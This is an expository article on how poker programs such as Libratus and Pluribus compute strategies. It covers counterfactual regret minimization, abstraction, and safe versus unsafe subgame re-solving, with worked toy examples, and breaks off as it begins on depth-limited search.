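# Depth-limited search and subgame solving in six-player no-limit poker

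## The game and the basic tools for playing it by computer

In 2019 Pluribus, a program by the computer scientists Brown and Sandholm (2019), beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. After the first betting round of a hand, the program computed a new strategy for the part of the game it had reached, searching only a limited distance ahead.

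### The rules

In the matches that Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), six players start each hand with $10,000 apiece. Before any cards are dealt, Player 1 must put $50 into the pot (the small blind) and Player 2 must put in $100 (the big blind). Each player then receives two private cards from a 52-card deck, and Player 3 begins the first round of betting, called the pre-flop. The dealer reveals three community cards, which all players share, before the second round (the flop), a fourth before the third round (the turn), and a fifth before the last (the river). Player 1, if still in the hand, acts first in every round after the pre-flop.

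On each turn a player folds, calls or raises. Folding gives up the hand and any money already in the pot. Calling matches the largest contribution so far. Raising exceeds it, by at least $100 for the first raise of a round and by at least the size of the previous raise after that. "No-limit" means that a raise is limited only by the money the player has left. The round ends once everyone still in the hand has acted and has put in the same amount. If all players but one fold, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the pot goes to the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five community cards, and players with equal hands split it.

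After each hand, the seats rotate by one and every stack is reset to $10,000. Ordinary cash games don't reset stacks, but Brown and Sandholm did so that they could treat each hand as a separate sample when measuring win rates. Win rates are given in mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind won per hand, and 1 mbb here is ten cents. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues report in *DeepStack* (2017) that professionals consider 50 mbb/game a sizeable margin in two-player poker, and that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game. At a six-player table, a player who folds every hand loses 250 mbb/game because the blinds come round less often.

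### Planning for hands one does not hold

Everything in this game is public except the players' private cards. Because of those cards, a poker player can't choose the best action from the current situation alone, as a chess player can. The value of a bet also depends on which other hands the player would bet with. Brown and Sandholm point out that if a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will know to fold every time, and the hand will earn nothing extra. The bet makes money only if the player would also make it with some worse hands.

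A player can calculate how often to bluff. Suppose two players remain on the river with $100 in the pot, and one bets $100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The other wins $200 by calling a bluff and loses $100 by calling the unbeatable hand, so calling breaks even when exactly one bet in three is a bluff. If the bettor bluffs less often than that, the opponent does best to fold every time, and if more often, to call every time. The right frequency depends on all the hands the bettor might have, so the bettor's two actual cards aren't enough to determine it. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. When Pluribus searches, it first computes how it would act with every hand it could hold, then takes the action for the hand it has.

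In game theory, an *information set* is the set of all positions a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. In two-player hold'em, a player dealt two aces could be facing any of 1,225 opposing hands before the betting starts, and those 1,225 positions form one information set. With five opponents, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ possible deals of the other hands. The player must choose each action with the same probability in every position in the set, because the player cannot tell which one is real.

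A *public state* is the set of all positions that look the same to an observer who sees no private cards. In poker, the betting so far and the community cards determine the public state. At any public state, each player has a *range*, the probability of each private hand the player could hold, given the play so far. Before the first action, every hand is equally likely. After that, the range follows from the player's strategy by Bayes' rule. If a player always raises with a pair of aces but raises with a seven and a two only one time in ten, a raise multiplies the probability of the aces relative to the seven and two by ten.

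A *strategy* gives a probability for each available action at every information set where the player has to act. A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player. A player's *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' fixed strategies. A profile is a *Nash equilibrium* when every strategy in it is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

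### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose between two players

Rock-paper-scissors shows why an equilibrium strategy is worth playing in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The equilibrium strategy picks each gesture with probability one third. An opponent who always plays rock against it wins, ties and loses a third of the time each, for an average of zero. Paper and scissors also average zero, and so does any mixture of the three. Even an opponent who knows the strategy in advance cannot come out ahead on average.

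At an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent is already playing a best response, so changing strategy cannot raise the opponent's winnings, which are the player's losses. An equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least its equilibrium value against any opponent. That value is zero if the rules favour neither side, or if the players keep swapping seats, as they do in two-player poker. The argument holds only for two players, because with three, an opponent's change of strategy can hurt one player and benefit another.

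*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. It is how much the strategy loses to a best response, compared with equilibrium play:

exploitability(σ₁) = u₁(σ\*) − u₁(σ₁, BR(σ₁))

Here u₁ is player 1's average winnings, σ\* is an equilibrium profile, σ₁ is the strategy being tested and BR(σ₁) is the opponent's best response to it. Against a player who chooses rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of the games and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. The exploitability of that strategy is therefore 0.1, while that of always playing rock is 1.

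An unbeatable strategy doesn't necessarily win. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time only ties on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. An equilibrium player does better in poker, where opponents can make many mistakes that cost them money even against someone who isn't trying to exploit them. Brown and Sandholm observe that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect an opponent's weaknesses. Trying to exploit a weakness is also risky, because the opponent can change strategy.

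### Counterfactual regret minimization

Nearly all strong hold'em programs of the 2010s used some form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to find an equilibrium in a game this large. CFR improves a strategy by playing it against itself, using a rule called regret matching. The regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the player's actual choice earned, with the opponent's play held fixed. Regret matching keeps a running total of regret for each action and next time chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

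Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, apply the rule to two games of rock-paper-scissors. In the first game, the player chooses rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The player therefore stops playing rock and plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table shows their two games and adds a third.

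| Game | Player | Opponent | Regrets added (rock, paper, scissors) | Running totals | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 3/6, 2/6 |
| 3 | paper | scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

After three straight losses the player has reached the equilibrium, but only by luck, and will not stay there. If the player's rock beats scissors in a fourth game, paper and scissors get regrets of −2 and −1, and the next probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6. The current strategy keeps shifting like this. An opponent who knew the rule could do the same calculations and exploit each shift, so regret matching is a poor way to play against a live adversary, but it is useful in self-play. When both sides follow it in a two-player zero-sum game, the *average* of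 each side's strategies over all the games converges, and the two averages together approach a Nash equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot say that the point people most often misunderstand about CFR is that the average strategy converges but the final one need not.

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, extended the idea in 2007 to games with many successive decisions and hidden cards. Their algorithm keeps separate regret totals for each information set.

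1. Set all totals to zero, so that every player begins by acting at random.
2. At each information set, work out what each action would earn if everyone then carried on with the current strategies, and subtract what the player's current mixture of actions earns there.
3. Multiply the difference by the probability that chance and the *other* players would bring the game to that point. The player's own earlier actions count as certain, as though the player had steered there on purpose. This is the "counterfactual" in the name.
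4. Add the result to the totals and use regret matching to get the strategy for the next iteration.
5. Add the current strategy to the running average, giving it more weight the more likely the player's own actions were to lead there, and repeat from the second step.

Written out, the regret for action a at information set I is a sum over the positions h in that set:

r(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · [v(h, a) − v(h)]

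where π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability from the third step, v(h, a) is the value of taking a at h, and v(h) is the value of the current mixture.

Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards numbered 1 to 3, is small enough to watch this happen. Two players put in one chip each and receive one card each. A player may pass or bet one more chip. Passing after a bet means folding, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. Suppose the first player holds the 1, which loses every showdown. In the first iteration both players pass or bet with equal probability. Betting loses half a chip on average, because the opponent folds half the time (+1) and calls half the time (−2). Passing loses 1.25 chips on average, partly because the player's random strategy sometimes calls a bet. So in the second iteration the player always bets with the 1, which is bluffing far too often.

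The opponent's regrets have also changed, so an opponent holding the 2 or the 3 now calls every bet. Bluffing with the 1 now loses two chips, while passing and then folding would lose one. In twenty-fourths of a chip, the running total for betting stays at 3 and the total for passing rises from −3 to 5, so in the third iteration the player bluffs with the 1 three times in eight. The algorithm computes this frequency from the rules of poker and the running totals, without any advice about when to bluff.

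Zinkevich and colleagues proved why local bookkeeping is enough. A player's overall regret is how much more the best single fixed strategy would have earned per iteration, looking back. They showed that it can never exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets, so driving down each of those separately drives down the whole. After T iterations it is at most

Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

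where Δ is the gap between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategies. That last step, from low regret to equilibrium, holds for two-player zero-sum games and is not guaranteed beyond them. The square root in the bound is a nuisance in practice, since halving it takes four times as many iterations.

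With enough hardware, one can run CFR on a real poker game in full. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that plays two-player ("heads-up") hold'em with fixed bet sizes ("limit"). To compute its strategy, 200 machines with 24 processor cores each ran a faster variant of CFR for 68.5 days and used 10.9 terabytes of disk. The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved, meaning that if a person played the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, their winnings would still not show with 95 percent confidence that Cepheus falls short of a perfect strategy.

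### Abstraction and blueprints

Two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰. Nobody can run CFR on a game that large, so programs solve an *abstraction*, a smaller version of the game made by merging similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes. A *blueprint* is a coarse strategy for the whole game, computed before play, usually by running CFR on an abstraction. A program that plays from a blueprint alone looks up the merged group that contains its cards and the abstract betting sequence closest to the real one, then chooses an action at random according to the probabilities stored there.

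Some hands can be merged without losing any information. Before the flop, the two and six of spades are worth exactly as much as the two and six of hearts, and treating such hands as one reduces 1,326 hands to 169. By the river, more than 2.4 billion combinations of private and community cards remain even after all such merging, so programs also have to group hands that differ in value, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues sorted card sequences in limit hold'em into ten groups on each round, using a measure of their chance of winning that gave a bonus to hands whose prospects were still uncertain. This abstraction reduced 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 57 million. Bet sizes are easier to reduce, because betting $201 instead of $200 makes little difference. A typical abstraction keeps a handful of sizes, expressed as fractions of the pot.

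Pluribus also has a blueprint, but it uses the blueprint by itself only for most of its decisions before the flop, because all blueprints of this kind have two weaknesses.

A program that puts two hands in one group has to play them identically, even where it should call with one and fold the other. Measuring exploitability within the abstract game doesn't reveal the resulting losses. Zinkevich and colleagues measured their best strategy this way and got 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand, which looks almost perfect. Years later, a faster method made it possible to compute exploitability in the full game of limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues list 298 mbb/game for Hyperborean 2007, a competition program from the same university that was also built with a variant of CFR.

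In no-limit play the losses are much larger. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent that can read a program's strategy. It updates the program's range after each action, without merging hands, then picks the most profitable action under the crude assumption that nobody will bet again. Since this is a legal way to play, a true best response would win at least as much. Four leading competition programs each lost more than 3,000 mbb/game to this opponent, whereas folding every hand would have lost 750. To isolate the effect of merged hands, they also restricted the opponent to bet sizes that two of the programs had in their abstractions. Those two still lost over 4,700 mbb/game.

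The other weakness is that the blueprint includes only a few bet sizes, and opponents can choose others. The standard remedy used to be rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of a program that responds to a bid of $150 as if it were $200. The program then calculates with the wrong pot size and the wrong price for calling.

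Lisý and Bowling could measure this separately because their program kept every card distinct and simplified only the betting, allowing just fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Against an opponent limited to the same four options, it lost only 90 mbb/game to a full best response. When their simple exploiter had 56 options on the last two rounds, the program lost 2,403. Randomising the rounding reduced the loss only to about 1,981. This program played with stacks half as deep as the others did, so the comparison with their losses is rough, but the result shows that a program that keeps every card distinct can still lose heavily if that leaves it memory for only a few bets.

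These worst-case figures assume an opponent who can read the program's strategy, which no human opponent can do. In ordinary matches, the top three programs of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within about 17 mbb/game of each other, since programs with similar weaknesses rarely exploit them in each other. But a team of professionals beat the abstraction-based program Claudico by 91 mbb/game in 2015. In 2022, a commercial program that computes its strategy during play beat Slumbot, which looks its strategy up, by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands, according to the vendor's own *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). The winner also used deep learning, so computing during play may not account for the entire margin.

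Cepheus avoided both weaknesses in 2015 by solving a game small enough to need no lossy abstraction. Two later programs played two-player no-limit hold'em by computing new strategies during a hand. DeepStack, by Moravčík and colleagues, beat a pool of 33 professionals in matches that ended in December 2016, and was published in 2017. Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, beat four specialists in the two-player game in January 2017. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) explains its main techniques. Pluribus followed two years later and played the six-player game.

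## Re-solving part of a game during play

By the flop or the turn, the cards and bets so far have ruled out most of the game. What remains is small enough for a program to compute a new strategy during play, one that distinguishes hands that the blueprint merged and includes the exact bet an opponent has just made. Chess programs have always searched from the current position, but a poker program that simply does the same can lose more than it would by following the blueprint.

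### What a subgame has to contain

The best move in a chess position depends only on what can follow it, so a program can find that move without considering how the players reached the position or which other positions they avoided. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) illustrates the benefit by comparing checkers with two-player limit hold'em. Checkers has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and researchers solved it in 2007 by splitting it into pieces. Two-player limit hold'em has fewer, 9 × 10¹⁷, but nobody had solved it when the paper was written, largely because nobody knew how to split it.

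A poker player knows the current information set but not the current position, so a search has to start from many positions at once. A *subgame* is a set of positions that includes everything that can follow from any position in it and every position that some player cannot tell apart from one in it. In poker, that means everything from a public state onward. Game theorists usually define the word more narrowly, as a part of the game that begins at a single position everyone can identify. With two players on the river, each could hold any of 1,081 hands, and the subgame begins with 1,070,190 possible deals.

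To solve a subgame, a program needs a probability for each of those deals. If both players have followed the blueprint up to this point, Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(h) = π(h) / Σ π(h′)

Here h is one of the starting positions, π(h) is the probability that chance and the two blueprint strategies would lead to it, and the sum runs over all the starting positions. In poker, π(h) is the probability of dealing those two hands, times each player's probability of betting as they did with their hand. The program combines the two ranges and leaves out deals in which both players hold the same card.

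### Unsafe re-solving and the Coin Toss game

Unsafe re-solving assumes these probabilities are correct and solves the subgame. In their 2017 paper on the techniques behind Libratus, Brown and Sandholm use a small game called Coin Toss to show what can go wrong.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 1 plays, and player 2 has to guess how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 may also forfeit, which gives player 1 $1. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins.

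The subgame consists of player 2's guess. If player 2 guesses heads with probability q and never forfeits, playing earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. At q = 1/4, these averages are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as selling, so player 1 gains nothing by playing instead of selling and averages zero over the whole game. Player 2 can't do better, because player 1 can always sell.

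If the two sale prices are swapped, tails becomes the lucky side and Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads three quarters of the time, although nothing inside the subgame has changed. Player 2 therefore cannot find the best strategy by analyzing the guess alone.

Suppose that in a poor blueprint, player 1 plays with probability 3/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, while player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. When player 1 plays, the probability of heads is, by Bayes' rule, (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2), or 60 percent. Unsafe re-solving therefore has player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can respond by selling on heads and playing on tails, which earns $0.50 and $1 respectively, or $0.75 on average. Player 1 could earn at most $0.50 on average against the blueprint, so re-solving has made player 2 more exploitable.

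A better blueprint doesn't fix the problem. One equilibrium strategy for player 1 is to play whether the coin lands heads or tails. If that is the blueprint, heads and tails are equally likely in the subgame. Every guess then earns player 2 the same, so a solver may return any of them, including "always heads". Burch and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, treated as a game in which one player chooses first in secret. If the first player chooses each gesture a third of the time, every response earns zero on average, including always playing rock, but always playing rock loses if the first player switches to paper.

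They also measured the effect in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They started from an almost exact equilibrium, discarded the second-round strategy and rebuilt it by unsafe re-solving. Exploitability settled at around 0.080 chips per hand, however long the solver ran. With their own method, exploitability kept falling toward zero as the number of CFR iterations grew.

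### The CFR-D gadget

That method is part of the CFR-D algorithm (the D stands for decomposition). It adds one choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame, which protects the re-solving player against whatever the opponent may have done earlier. A subgame with this added choice is called a *gadget game*.

1. For each private hand the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame, compute the most the opponent could earn with it from there on against the blueprint. This is the hand's blueprint value.
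2. Deal the hands with probabilities that depend on chance and on the re-solving player's own range. Leave out the opponent's range, as though the opponent had steered toward this subgame with every hand.
3. After seeing the hand, the opponent either stops and collects its blueprint value or follows into the subgame and plays on.
4. Solve this game and keep only the re-solving player's strategy.

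In Coin Toss, stopping pays player 1 nothing with heads and $0.50 with tails. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 would continue with tails and collect $1, so the solver can't use that strategy. The acceptable strategies are those in which player 2 guesses heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time.

The opponent can secure each hand's blueprint value by choosing to stop, and the re-solving player can keep the opponent from getting more than that in total by playing the blueprint. At an equilibrium of the gadget game, every hand is therefore worth exactly its blueprint value, and choosing to follow with that hand cannot be worth more.

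This is the condition that the safety theorem needs. Write V(I, σ) for the most player 1 can earn from information set I onward when player 2 uses strategy σ. Let σ be player 2's blueprint, and σ′ the same strategy with the new one substituted in the subgame. The theorem that Burch and colleagues proved is:

If V(I, σ′) ≤ V(I, σ) for every information set I of player 1 at the start of the subgame, then exploitability(σ′) ≤ exploitability(σ).

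The proof works backwards from the subgame to the start of the game.

1. At the start of the subgame, no hand is worth more to player 1 than before, by assumption. At decisions that cannot lead to the subgame, nothing has changed.
2. Go back to player 1's previous decision. The value of each action there is an average over what can come next, and the weights depend only on chance and on player 2's earlier strategy, which re-solving left alone. If none of the values in the average has risen, the average hasn't either. Player 1 takes the best action available, and the best of several values cannot rise unless one of them does.
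3. Repeat this back to the first decision. Player 1's best response to σ′ earns no more than player 1's best response to σ.
4. Player 2 loses exactly what player 1 wins, so player 2's worst-case loss has not grown.

The fourth step holds only in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings equal the other's losses. The gadget also depends on this equality, because without it, maximizing player 2's winnings would not necessarily keep player 1's down. Li and Huang (2026) observe in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that every two-player guarantee of this kind relies on the equality, and that Pluribus re-solves without a guarantee.

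Burch and colleagues designed CFR-D mainly to save memory. It divides the game into a trunk (the early part) and many subgames. On each iteration it solves the subgames one at a time, uses their values to update the trunk, and discards their strategies. During play, the program rebuilds the strategy for whichever subgame it reaches. They estimated that this would fit two-player limit hold'em into less than 16 gigabytes, while a complete strategy would take more than 200 terabytes. CFR-D needs more computing time, however, because the work needed to reach an error of ε grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

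To re-solve part of a game during play, a program needs only its own range and the opponent's value for each hand. DeepStack carried these two lists from one decision to the next and re-solved every time it had to act, a method called continual re-solving. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a program that does the same in games with and without hidden information. Neither program solves to the end of the hand when the end is far away, so both also need an estimate of the value of each position where the search stops.

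### Margins and gifts

A method for rebuilding a strategy may not improve it. In Coin Toss, the blueprint already solves the CFR-D gadget, so player 2 might keep forfeiting a quarter of the time, even though guessing either heads or tails would be better.

*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding the largest improvement the guarantee allows. The *margin* of an opponent's hand is its blueprint value minus the most the opponent can earn with it against the new strategy. The CFR-D gadget only keeps margins from going negative, while this method makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In its gadget game, the opponent chooses a starting hand, and that hand's blueprint value is subtracted from each payoff. The opponent picks the hand with the smallest margin, so the solver has to improve its strategy against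 that hand.

If the opponent's best response reaches the subgame with a given hand, exploitability falls by at least that hand's margin times the probability that chance and the re-solving player would lead to that situation. In Coin Toss, the max-margin solution guesses heads with probability 5/8 and tails with probability 3/8, which makes both margins $0.25. The coin lands tails half the time, so the guaranteed reduction is $0.125, which matches the fall in player 1's highest average payoff from $0.50 to $0.375.

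That is still well above zero, because the gadget leaves out the option of selling. Against the blueprint, playing with heads earns player 1 nothing, while selling earns $0.50, so player 1 gives up $0.50 by playing. Brown and Sandholm call this amount a *gift*. Player 2 can let the value of playing with heads rise by that much without giving player 1 a reason to play, which allows a better defense against tails. Their method, reach subgame solving, adds such gifts to the stopping payoffs. Guessing heads a quarter of the time then becomes an acceptable solution. Maximizing the smallest margin with the gift included instead makes player 2 guess heads half the time, which lowers player 1's best average to $0.25.

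| Player 2's strategy | Heads / tails / forfeit | Playing with heads earns | Playing with tails earns | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Max-margin | 5/8, 3/8, 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

A program can't use the same gift in full in more than one subgame. It re-solves only the subgame it reaches, but the opponent can work out what it would do in each of the others, so to the opponent this is the same as re-solving them all in advance. Suppose that after player 1 plays, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical guessing games. Considered alone, the first game could give a heads coin a value of $1, since player 1 gets there only half the time and would average $0.50. But if the program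 reasoned the same way about the second game, playing with heads would be worth $1 overall, twice the $0.50 sale price. Capping the value at $0.50 in each game avoids this. Hold'em has 1,755 essentially different flops, so a gift shared among them adds very little to each.

### What re-solving did to exploitability

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in versions of no-limit hold'em small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and turn hold'em after the third, and both allow only a few bet sizes. The blueprints merged the hands of the last round into groups, and re-solving began as soon as the cards for that round were dealt.

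They also tried a variant that gives up the guarantee. The blueprint value of a hand is what a perfect opponent could win with it against the blueprint, so if the blueprint is bad, holding the opponent to that value achieves little. They replaced it with an estimate of the hand's value when both sides play well. A coarse abstraction can supply such estimates even when its strategies are poor. In one flop game, player 2 wins about 37 mbb/game in perfect play. An abstraction 0.02 percent the size of the game produced a strategy for player 1 that loses 112 mbb/game to a best response, yet its estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb/game. With estimates, the theorem guarantees only that exploitability is at most the best achievable level plus twice the largest error in the estimates.

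Requiring a new strategy to meet the estimate for every hand can also be too strict. Suppose the opponent's estimated value is 1 with one hand and 10 with another. A strategy that limits the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99 meets the requirement, while one that limits the opponent to 1.01 and 0 fails it, though the second is almost certainly better. Brown and Sandholm therefore treated each stopping payoff as a random draw around the estimate, so that slightly exceeding the estimate for one hand no longer outweighs a large reduction for another.

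The table gives exploitability in mbb/game for the larger flop game, with blueprints of three sizes, and for the turn game with its finest blueprint.

| Method | Flop, 200 groups | Flop, 2,000 groups | Flop, 30,000 groups | Turn, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| CFR-D gadget | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
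| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| CFR-D gadget with estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same with gifts and random payoffs | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Across three games with three blueprints each, unsafe re-solving beat all the guaranteed methods in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint, and nothing in the set-up indicated that this would happen. The guaranteed methods never made the strategy more exploitable, but they often left most of the blueprint's exploitability in place. Using estimates gave nearly all of the benefit of unsafe re-solving without the large increase in exploitability, although in the 30,000-group game the plain version was slightly worse than the CFR-D gadget.

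### Bets that are not in the blueprint

Re-solving also removes the need to round an opponent's bet to the nearest size in the blueprint. In *nested* re-solving, the program builds a subgame that begins with the opponent's actual bet, solves it, and uses the result as its blueprint from then on. If the opponent later makes a bet that the new strategy doesn't include, the program re-solves again.

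The blueprint has no values for a bet it does not contain, so Brown and Sandholm use the opponent's estimated value just before the bet. They assume that the blueprint's own options include one nearly as good as the new bet, which means the method is no longer strictly safe. Unsafe re-solving cannot apply Bayes' rule to such a bet, because the blueprint does not give the probability that the opponent would make it with each hand. The program has to go back to the point before the bet, add the new size to the options there, and solve the larger subgame that starts at that point.

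In a test of this, one player in flop hold'em could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or the full pot, while the other player's strategy did not include the three-quarter bet. No hands were merged, so any loss came from the missing bet size. When the second player used a leading method of rounding bets, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game. The CFR-D gadget reduced this to 150, unsafe re-solving to 148, max-margin to 122 and max-margin with gifts to 119. The differences between the re-solving methods were small compared with the gain from re-solving instead of rounding.

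Libratus used nested re-solving from the turn onward, solving again after every later bet by its opponent. It beat the four specialists by 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands.

### Why unsafe re-solving often wins more

A strategy's exploitability is its loss to a perfect opponent, so a less exploitable strategy can still win less in a match against an actual one. Burch and colleagues measured both exploitability and match winnings in Leduc hold'em, starting from a strategy that merged some hands and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Safe re-solving lowered that to between 0.23 and 0.29, while with unsafe re-solving it was 0.39. But against the original strategy, the unsafe version won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the safe one.

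In that match, the unsafe method's assumption was true. The opponent had played the first round exactly as the blueprint predicted, so the ranges were right and the solver could concentrate on the hands the opponent was likely to hold. A safe method has to guard against every hand, however unlikely, so it gives up some profit against common hands to protect against rare ones. Burch and colleagues suggest using the unsafe method when there is reliable information about the opponent's earlier play, and the safe one otherwise.

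The advantage depends on the game. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) had programs with different re-solving methods play each other. Each program re-solved at every decision and looked only a short way ahead. Unsafe re-solving did well and max-margin did badly in Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids. In Liar's dice, the results were reversed.

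They also compared exploitability across many blueprints and found that unsafe re-solving does well when the blueprint is poor but less well as the blueprint improves. The rock-paper-scissors case suggests a reason. Close to equilibrium, a player is nearly indifferent between several actions, so a solver that trusts the predicted ranges has little basis for choosing how often to play each one, and those frequencies protect the player if the opponent deviates.

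### Equally valid solutions that play differently

A gadget game usually has infinitely many equilibria, all of which satisfy the safety theorem. Until recently, programs used whichever one the solver found, but Kubíček and colleagues showed that the choice matters a great deal.

This problem already appears in Coin Toss. In the CFR-D gadget, every acceptable strategy for player 2 gives player 1 the same result, the stopping payoff. The full game has no stopping payoff, and player 1's best average ranges from $0.25 against even guesses to $0.50 against the blueprint. The max-margin solution allows $0.375, more than even guesses do, so always preferring the largest margin would be a mistake here. Kubíček and colleagues construct a game in which two solutions of the same gadget have exploitabilities of 4/9 and 0. At an equilibrium of that gadget, the opponent stops with certain hands, so the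 solution need not play well against them, even though the opponent has to play those hands in the real game.

They fix this by forcing the opponent to enter the subgame with every hand at least a tiny fraction of the time, and letting that fraction shrink toward zero. The solver must then play sensibly against all hands, and the guarantee still holds. The weight it gives each hand depends on how often that hand enters, which they recommend setting in proportion to the opponent's range in the blueprint. Unsafe re-solving also uses the blueprint range to predict the opponent's hands, but here the solver uses that prediction only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

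They tested this in Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Liar's dice, using 25 blueprints from successive stages of CFR and 20 random ones for each game. The refined solutions were consistently at least as good as the ordinary ones, and in some cases they cut exploitability by more than half. Using the blueprint's range with the CFR-D gadget gave results comparable to unsafe re-solving without the risk of ending up worse than the blueprint. In Leduc hold'em this combination also beat max-margin, which researchers had long considered the better gadget. CFR needs more iterations to converge fully to a refined solution, but stopping early did no worse than ordinary re-solving.

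A wrong prediction can still keep the refined solution from improving on the blueprint. In the Coin Toss blueprint, player 1 plays mostly with heads, so in the refined solution player 2 guesses heads three quarters of the time, the most that safety permits. Player 1's best average is then $0.50, the same as against the blueprint.

There are also blueprints that neither gadget can improve. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the opponent chooses first in secret and the blueprint always answers with rock. An opponent who chose scissors loses every time. Any change to the strategy would let scissors lose less often, and the gadgets forbid raising the value of any of the opponent's hands, so the only safe solution is to keep playing rock. A larger construction avoids this problem by also modeling the points where the opponent could have avoided the subgame. It grows with the length of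 the game, and the program needs a reliable estimate of what the opponent could have earned at each of those points.

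## What a position is worth when the search stops early

Libratus re-solved only from the turn onward, because its subgames always ran to the end of the hand and any that began earlier were too large to solve in time. For the first two betting rounds it used a precomputed strategy that took millions of core hours and terabytes of memory, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. To re-solve earlier, a program has to stop its search partway through the hand and assign a value to each position where it stops, called a *leaf*. Chess programs have valued leaves for decades, but in poker a leaf has no single fixed value.

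### Why a chess position has a fixed value

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead, then uses an evaluation function to estimate what each leaf (a position where the search stops) is worth if both sides play perfectly from there. It works back from the leaves, assuming that each side picks its best move. If the estimates were exact, this procedure would always find an optimal move. A position that White can win is worth a win no matter how often White reaches it.

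A poker player's best continuation depends on how likely each possible position is, and that depends on the strategy the search is still computing.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors played in turns. Player 1 secretly writes down a gesture, and player 2 then answers without seeing it. Player 1 searches one move ahead, so there are three leaves, one for each gesture. Suppose the leaf values are calculated with player 2 playing the equilibrium strategy, which chooses each gesture a third of the time. All three leaves are then worth zero, so every gesture and every mixture of gestures scores the same, and the search may well return "always rock". Player 2 can then switch to always playing paper and win every game.

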